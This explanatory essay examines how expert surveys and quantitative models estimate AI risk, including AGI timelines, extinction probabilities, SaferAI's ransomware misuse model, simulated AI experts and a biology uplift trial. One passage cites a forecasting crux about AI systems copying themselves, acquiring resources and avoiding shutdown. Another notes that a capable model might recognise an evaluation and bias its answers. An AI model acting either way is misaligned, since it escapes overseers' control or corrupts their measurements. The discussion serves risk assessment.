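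In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined more loosely as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much harder test for AGI when it surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. An AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

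These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. An official who took 2050 as the date with even odds would be about seven years too early. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

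Strictly speaking, the panel forecast how its members would vote, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. Voting is a practical way to settle a vague question, but it has already led to a reporting error. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference.

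### What "10%" refers to

The AI Impacts survey also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest edition the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

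The median doubled in a year, but concern may not have, because people who answer such questions favour round numbers. Portfolio reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If one respondent in fifty had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen back to about 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey partly on the grounds that four wordings of the extinction question produced similar medians, but the answers were not fully consistent. In 2022 the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but 10% when the question covered only cases in which humans lose control of AI. The second question covers a subset of the first, so its median should have been no higher. Different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that any one respondent gave contradictory answers.

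The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the latest edition, and about 10% of the recipients answered. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may not open the email. The 2023 team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes bias from differences such as career stage less likely, but we still don't know what the nonrespondents think about extinction. If we make no assumption about their views, the share of invited researchers who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, the share would be about 28%.

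In September 2026, news outlets reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

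Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, a much narrower event than the survey's, which includes disempowerment and has no deadline. A consistent forecaster would give his event a lower probability, but the answers for both are around 10%. Many people seem to use "10%" to mean "a serious risk that I don't expect to happen". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 language models and got the same figure. Their answers add little independent evidence, because such models learn from human writing, including reports of these surveys.

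Expert probabilities of smaller catastrophes can also be hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. American agencies often value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had very different events in mind.

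The highest figure was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it would narrow if more experts took part, even if all of them were guessing. Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

### The 250-fold disagreement

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It brought together a "concerned" group of eleven AI experts and a "skeptical" group of eleven people, most of them superforecasters. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably drastic and lasting loss) by 2100 was 0.25 in the concerned group and 0.001 in the skeptical group.

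The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between their forecasts by about one percentage point.

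By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the skeptical group's had risen to 0.12%, so they still differed by a factor of about 170. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side had spent weeks considering the other's arguments. They disagreed about how fast the world changes, how well societies respond to danger, and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Their forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

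A regulator who wants a single probability has to choose how to combine the two groups' estimates. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 12.6%, which is eight times the geometric mean (the square root of their product) of about 1.6%. The choice of average affects the answer much as the choice of curve did for the control rods in the Reactor Safety Study. It is better to report both groups' estimates, with their reasons.

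### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not use probabilities of existential risk from AI at all. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens the people who would have used them and owes them an explanation. If the explanation is a probability, the forecaster must be able to justify it with past cases, a tested theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available.

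#### Past cases

An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, called a reference class, but human extinction by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't predict from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

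An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, replied that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and analysts still try to estimate the risk of escalation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between nuclear and AI risk is one of degree. But nuclear war involves known weapons and a record of crises and close calls, so analysts have more evidence to use.

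#### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Analysts of AI risk have no comparable theory. They can break a catastrophe down into steps and estimate the probability of each, which makes their reasoning easier to inspect, but most of these estimates are still judgements.

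Subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Among AI experts, the median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Saeri and colleagues report the tournament's estimate as "roughly a 3% chance", which leaves out the superforecasters.

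The Metaculus employee expects such a spread because people hold different views of how the world works. She argues that stating the numbers shows where they disagree and that tracking them over time is useful. Metaculus's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This is good evidence for forecasting wars, but people forecasting extinction have nothing like troop movements to watch and won't find out within weeks whether they were right.

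#### Records of accuracy

The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, so they paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on short-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when there is little evidence to find, because the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is then to repeat the last published median.

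They also argue that an ordinary track record cannot reveal who exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

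These figures are correct for the case described, but they depend on how the test is designed. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, because luck on the ordinary questions would cancel out. A test made up only of rare events would need even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, we can be fairly confident that 1% was too high, since a true 1% would produce that result only about one time in twenty. We can therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks when there are hundreds of comparable events. There are none for extinction, so the conclusion holds for that question, but the general claim is too strong.

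Waiting to see whether a forecast of extinction comes true would do little to test it. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.11 to 1. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A forecast of extinction could meet that standard only if it came with predictions about earlier, smaller events, which forecasters can supply.

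#### Bias, and uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting communities overlap with groups that worry about existential risk. The logarithmic scoring rule may add to the bias because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose an estimate towards the higher end of the range.

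A forecaster can be right to report a probability higher than the value she considers most likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her overall probability is the weighted average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the most likely value. Anyone who compares the expected harm with the cost of a policy should use the 1%.

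A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That claim is itself a forecast without a reference class or a tested theory. They recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The Metaculus employee asked how much restrictions would increase the risk.

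They answer that the burden of proof is heavier for high estimates, because advocates use them to justify limits on freedom. This is a strong argument against banning a technology on the basis of a survey median. It is weaker against measures that restrict people little, such as a duty to report test results, and it is no reason to think the risk is low.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments and companies will do. More accurate forecasting would not solve this problem. A forecaster who expects strict regulation may give a low number, and an official who treats that number as evidence that regulation is unnecessary has misused it. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid this by asking about two scenarios. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance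 of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though the size of that drop is still a matter of judgement.

### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because outsiders can check them within a few years, but they warn that a checkable milestone may not mean much. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

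Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on the milestones that can now be checked, as Jacob Steinhardt's forecasters did with test scores up to 2023. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmark questions, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts gave them about 25%.

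More recent forecasts have shown the same tendency. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a baseline of 1.5. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which was most of the growth the forecasters had expected over more than eight months.

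Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who uses the extinction estimates to trust superforecasters over AI experts, because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in other fields' forecasting questions. The record on AI benchmarks counts against this advice, because the experts did better there, although both groups did badly. But the four benchmark questions provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because the same rapid improvement in language models decided all of them.

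The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the record does not show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction are right. A forecaster can be wrong about a mathematics contest and still be right that societies would contain a dangerous AI system. A catastrophe also depends on what AI systems do outside tests, and OpenAI's data showed that benchmark progress has run well ahead of success at real research tasks. A regulator can reasonably take the record as a reason to plan for capabilities that arrive earlier than the median forecast, but it is little help in estimating how much harm those capabilities will do.

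### Whether rounding loses information

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues tested whether a probability such as 37% is falsely precise when it comes from someone's judgement, since "unlikely" may seem more honest. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to a few levels that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, and compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts.

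Rounding the probabilities consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the last digits contained real information. The best forecasters' accuracy fell the most. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions that were about to close, or on one particular scoring rule. It is good evidence against dismissing every exact probability as false precision, at least in world politics.

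The finding probably carries over to short-term questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a certain score within a year. Most of the tournament's questions also closed within a year, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes on such questions. But precision only helps forecasters whose estimates are already informative. On AI benchmarks, forecasters have mainly erred by expecting too little progress, and giving 12% instead of "about 10%" would not have corrected that.

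The study offers little guidance on extinction forecasts. Friedman's team could measure how rounding affected accuracy because they knew whether the predicted events had happened. Their data also mostly concerned ordinary probabilities, where rounding visibly changes the score. If the true chance is 35% and a forecaster rounds it to 50%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.15², or 0.0225. If the true chance is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the score worsens by only about 0.00008, although the stated risk is ten times too high.

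Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have argued that two equal probabilities can deserve different amounts of confidence, depending on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that extinction forecasts do poorly on the first two. On the third, the 2023 study found that learning the answers to even its best questions about the years before 2030 would hardly bring the two groups closer together. A regulator given a figure such as 10% should therefore not treat it like a 10% chance of rain, and should ask for an assessment of all three factors along with it.

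## How models turn AI capabilities into estimates of harm

When experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a single step, a regulator has little to check. Some modellers therefore break a harm into parts, such as how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, and estimate each part separately. The Reactor Safety Study did the same for reactor accidents, using failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for attackers who use AI.

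### The scenario method

The research organisation SaferAI developed one of the two leading methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. They calculate the harm to expect from it in a year as

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

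An attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step succeeding. Experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step has worked.

The modellers first estimate every input for a world without useful AI, mostly from crime statistics and past cases. They then estimate uplift, which is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success or output. There is hardly any direct data on uplift, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step of an attack if it had full access to an AI system that could do that task but nothing harder.

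For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. They revise their answers in a second round, as in a Delphi study. With ten inputs and five tasks, each expert answers 50 such questions for one scenario.

The modellers turn each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1 and so cannot produce an impossible value. For quantities such as dollars they use a stretched version called PERT, whose mean is

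(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplies values drawn from these distributions, and the spread of the products is the published uncertainty.

### A ransomware scenario in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They published the full working for one, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

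Without AI, they assume ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has nine uncertain steps. The most likely values for the chance of success at each step range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives the attempt a 6.4% chance of success. About 128 attacks a year therefore succeed. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the expected loss is $102 million a year.

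They checked this against outside figures. The estimate implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out such attacks all collected as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This is reassuring about the ransoms, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the estimated damage.

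The next table shows how the inputs change when attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI systems of late 2025. The last three columns summarise 100,000 simulated draws.

| | Without AI, most likely | With AI, 5th percentile | With AI, most likely | With AI, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
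| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $279,000 | $703,000 | $1.8 million |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $192,000 | $627,000 | $1.1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The 90% interval for the expected loss runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower. For a future AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the interval runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million.

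The $102 million estimate without AI and the $103 million estimate with AI were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The first is the product of the most likely inputs. The second is the most likely value of the simulated product, which is a different quantity when the distributions are lopsided. Multiplying the most likely inputs for the AI case gives about $260 million, roughly two and a half times the figure without AI. The apparent fall in the chance of success, from 6.4% to 1.6%, comes from the same mismatch, since multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives 11%.

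The interval describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Losses in a very bad year could exceed $1.75 billion even if the average were far lower. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates harms that come in large part from a few rare disasters, and they recommend modelling those separately.

AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimate for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because of how the estimates were made. An AI model simulated the experts for these scenarios, and its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI. A narrower range expresses more confidence, but it can also lower the estimated risk when the best guess stays the same. For example, an input with a most likely value of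 10 and a range from 4 to 60 has a PERT mean of 17.3. If the range narrows to between 6 and 20, the mean falls to 11.

### How independence narrows an interval

In a hypothetical attack with five steps, the modeller's best guess is that each step succeeds half the time, and she is 90% sure that the true chance is between 0.3 and 0.7. (A beta distribution with both parameters set to 8 fits this description.) Her best guess for the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

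If she has underestimated what AI can do, she has probably underestimated it at every step. In the extreme case, where her errors are perfectly correlated, the chance of success ranges from 0.3⁵ (0.0024) to 0.7⁵ (0.17), a factor of about 70.

A simulation that draws the five probabilities independently gives a much narrower range, because low draws for some steps usually partly offset high draws for others.

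| How the errors are related | 90% interval for the whole attack | Spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% to 6.6% | About 7-fold | 3.1% |
| Moving together | 0.24% to 17% | About 70-fold | 5.1% |

The modeller is equally uncertain about each step in both rows, so her interval is ten times narrower in the first row only because she assumed the errors were independent. That assumption also lowers the average. Correlated errors make the five values more likely to be all high or all low, and multiplying five high values raises the average by more than multiplying five low values reduces it. If the errors were about halfway between independent and perfectly correlated, the spread would be a little under 30-fold.

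Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid in itself, because experts estimate each one on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. The product can therefore reflect the fact that an attacker who gets through one defence is more likely to get through the next. But multiplying does not correct errors in the experts' estimates, which can all be too high or all too low.

Murray and colleagues address part of the problem by taking all the inputs in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.3 for each of the five steps and another gives 0.7. Their method produces either 0.24% or 17%, so it preserves the disagreement. If the simulation picked an expert at random for each step, only one draw in sixteen would give either of those results, and the rest would fall in between. However, the simulation still draws the steps independently within each expert's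 answers. It also does not account for the fact that more criminals would probably attempt an attack that succeeds more often.

The published ransomware figures show how much it could matter whether errors in the different steps are related. With late-2025 AI, setting all nine steps to the low ends of their 90% ranges gives a 0.03% chance of success, and setting them all to the high ends gives 51%. The published interval runs from 0.44% to 15%, and the ratio of its high end to its low end is about 50 times smaller. Perfectly correlated errors are as unrealistic as unrelated ones, so a realistic interval lies somewhere between the two.

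Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating the correlations is laborious. A forecast model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make 45. Experts who struggle to estimate ten inputs would struggle more to estimate how 45 pairs are related.

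Modelers can link several distributions with a copula, a function that leaves each individual distribution unchanged. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends copulas for cases in which failures occur together, such as several AI agents going wrong at once. Murray and colleagues considered copulas but left them out for simplicity. It takes less work to run the simulation twice, once with independent draws and once with all the inputs moving together, and publish both intervals.

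### Bayesian networks

The other leading method, the Bayesian network, includes the connections between inputs in the forecast model. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. SaferAI's scenarios are simple Bayesian networks, each mostly a single chain of steps. Krystal Jackson and others have proposed larger networks that include the defences as well as the attack. These larger networks are meant for judging whether a threat has crossed a level at which a government should act, for example by pausing a release or ordering an audit.

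In the five-step attack, a Bayesian network could make every step depend on a common cause, such as whether AI systems are good at navigating unfamiliar computer networks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are, and that each step succeeds 70% of the time if they are and 30% of the time if they are not. Each step still has a 50% chance of success overall, but the whole attack now succeeds 8.5% of the time instead of 3.1%. An analyst can also see that finding out whether AI systems have this skill would change the estimate for the whole attack to 17% if they do or 0.24% if they don't.

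A network also updates related estimates when new evidence comes in. If testers see the first step succeed, the probability that AI systems have the skill rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance of success at the next step rises from 50% to 58%. A simulation that treats the steps as independent would keep that chance at 50%.

Gaining these advantages requires estimating many more probabilities. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would supply most of them, so a larger network could contain more guesswork than a chain. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop doubted whether the available data justified more complex models.

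### Benchmarks are not harm rates

Both methods have to estimate what criminals will do with AI systems from what those systems can do in tests. For the nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair.

Neither benchmark fits every input to the model. The modellers linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. They found no suitable benchmark for the ability to trick people, which is central to phishing.

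Even with a good match, there are no data on how much a given score changes the number of attacks or their success. Experts have to estimate this, and their answers in the ransomware study varied greatly, especially for quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

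Reviewers can catch some mistakes. As a test, the modellers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases, and the false probabilities were for a scenario without AI.

### Which scenarios to count

The attackers, targets and methods in the modellers' examples can be combined in 560 ways. The modellers covered nine of these combinations, favouring attacks that have been common in the past. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many such modelling methods give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they leave out most of the ways harm could occur.

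The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's estimates could be too high, because it assumes that every attacker gets around the developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. The modellers also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the average uplift across the nine chosen scenarios does not represent cybercrime as a whole. Nobody knows whether the missing scenarios lower the total by more than these other choices raise it.

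Attacks that have never happened are particularly hard to model. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing plants today, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. The modeller therefore has to invent an absolute number of attempts, with no past attempts to base it on.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limit on estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that a probability distribution requires a list of possible events, and nobody can complete that list for advanced AI. The paper proposes that one team should keep writing detailed disaster scenarios while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In 2024, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive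 car bomb in central Atlanta.

The procedure should make the list longer, and spelling out how a disaster would unfold may also expose implausible ones. But the underwriters would have no more data on AI disasters than anyone else. Their experience is in pricing events, and the insurers in the Atlanta exercise only had to estimate the losses, because the government told them to assume that the bomb went off.

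### Defenders and attackers adapt

A scenario fixes the target's defences at the start, but a real firm that sees more attacks may install better protection, possibly using AI. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for small firms over a year, but it is less plausible over longer periods. In a nine-step attack, a defence that halves the chance of success at two steps reduces the expected harm by three quarters.

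Attackers' methods and the ransoms they collect also change. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt files, but now it increasingly just steals them. One industry survey found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A model built on one year's data can therefore go out of date quickly, even if AI does not improve.

### AI systems as experts

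Few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to answer the modellers' questions. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. The ransomware table's results with AI also come from these simulated experts.

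In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the inputs are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The published upper figure of $1.75 billion might have been far higher if it had come from the human panel.

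The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, which narrows the interval. All five came from one AI model, which may explain the agreement. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that such a system could solve the easier tasks too.

Jackson and colleagues object that the evidence is circular, because an AI model is estimating the danger of AI models. A more capable model might also recognise the exercise and give biased answers. SaferAI's tests found that the estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks and changed sensibly when attackers were stronger or defences were better. Those results show that the answers are mostly coherent, but they could still be wrong. Simulated experts are useful for finding the questions that most need a human answer, but they should not count as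 independent support for a harm estimate.

### A measured input: novices in a biology laboratory

A randomized trial can measure uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

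Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), so one more or one fewer success would change the comparison. By a standard calculation, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it.

The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining results from the individual tasks, since far more people completed at least one. They estimated that AI made participants 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

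The trial gives a more certain estimate of the absolute difference than of the ratio. For the core sequence, the results suggest that the effect of AI on the success rate was between a fall of nine percentage points and a rise of six. This makes it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent virologists. But a harm model multiplies its inputs, so its estimates depend on the ratio.

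If uplift enters a harm estimate once, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 widens the range of the result by a factor of 3.5. If an attack has five steps and the same uplift applies to each, the central estimate is 1.4⁵, or 5.4 times the original risk, and the interval runs from 0.22 to 123 times. The upper end is possible only if the chance of completing all five steps without AI is below 1%. The errors are correlated in this case because a single unknown number affects every step.

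This well-designed experiment measured an input that other modellers have to guess, but it could not show whether AI helped or hindered. It also tested AI models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would take months and test only the systems available when it began.

### Whether rankings are more reliable than totals

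Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that two models may give widely different estimates of annual damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order.

Within a single scenario, safeguards can be compared without knowing the total harm. The model multiplies its inputs, so a safeguard that cuts the chance of one step by 40% cuts the total by 40%, whether that total is $9 million or $1.7 billion. It therefore reduces the estimated harm more than a safeguard that cuts the chance of another step by 20%.

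The ranking is less reliable when safeguards protect against different attacks. Suppose one safeguard would prevent 30% of the losses from ransomware and another would prevent 30% of the losses from phishing. Which is better depends on the total losses from each type of attack, and the estimate of either total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Regulators also need these totals to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost or whether a risk exceeds a legal threshold.

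A ranking also depends on estimates of what each safeguard would achieve, which usually come from the same experts. If attackers find a way around a stronger defence at one step, the 40% cut may turn out to be 5%. The cyber study's rankings of attack steps varied between scenarios, and the narrowed ranges from simulated experts distorted some of them.

The modellers also argue, as the Metaculus employee did about extinction forecasts, that people can use numbers to see where they disagree. This works even if the total is wrong, as long as the modellers publish their inputs, as SaferAI did for the ransomware scenario.

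### Job loss: 47% or 9%

Forecasts of job losses from automation predate models of AI misuse. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries.

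Frey and Osborne estimated the risk of automation for whole occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. An algorithm then learned how those judgements related to nine features of the work, such as the need for originality or manual dexterity, and calculated a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations in their data. If an occupation's probability was above 70%, they counted everyone in it as being at high risk.

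Arntz and her colleagues kept the 70% threshold for high risk but applied it to individual jobs instead of whole occupations, using a survey in which workers reported what they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, which put all of them in the high-risk group. In the survey, only 24% of these clerks could do their work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Many jobs in high-risk occupations therefore fell below the threshold.

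The threshold makes the difference look larger than it is. A job with a probability of 71% counts in full and one with 69% does not count at all, so modest changes in many probabilities can move millions of jobs from one group to the other. Both estimates also relied on the same original judgements about 70 occupations, so the second did not independently test those judgements.

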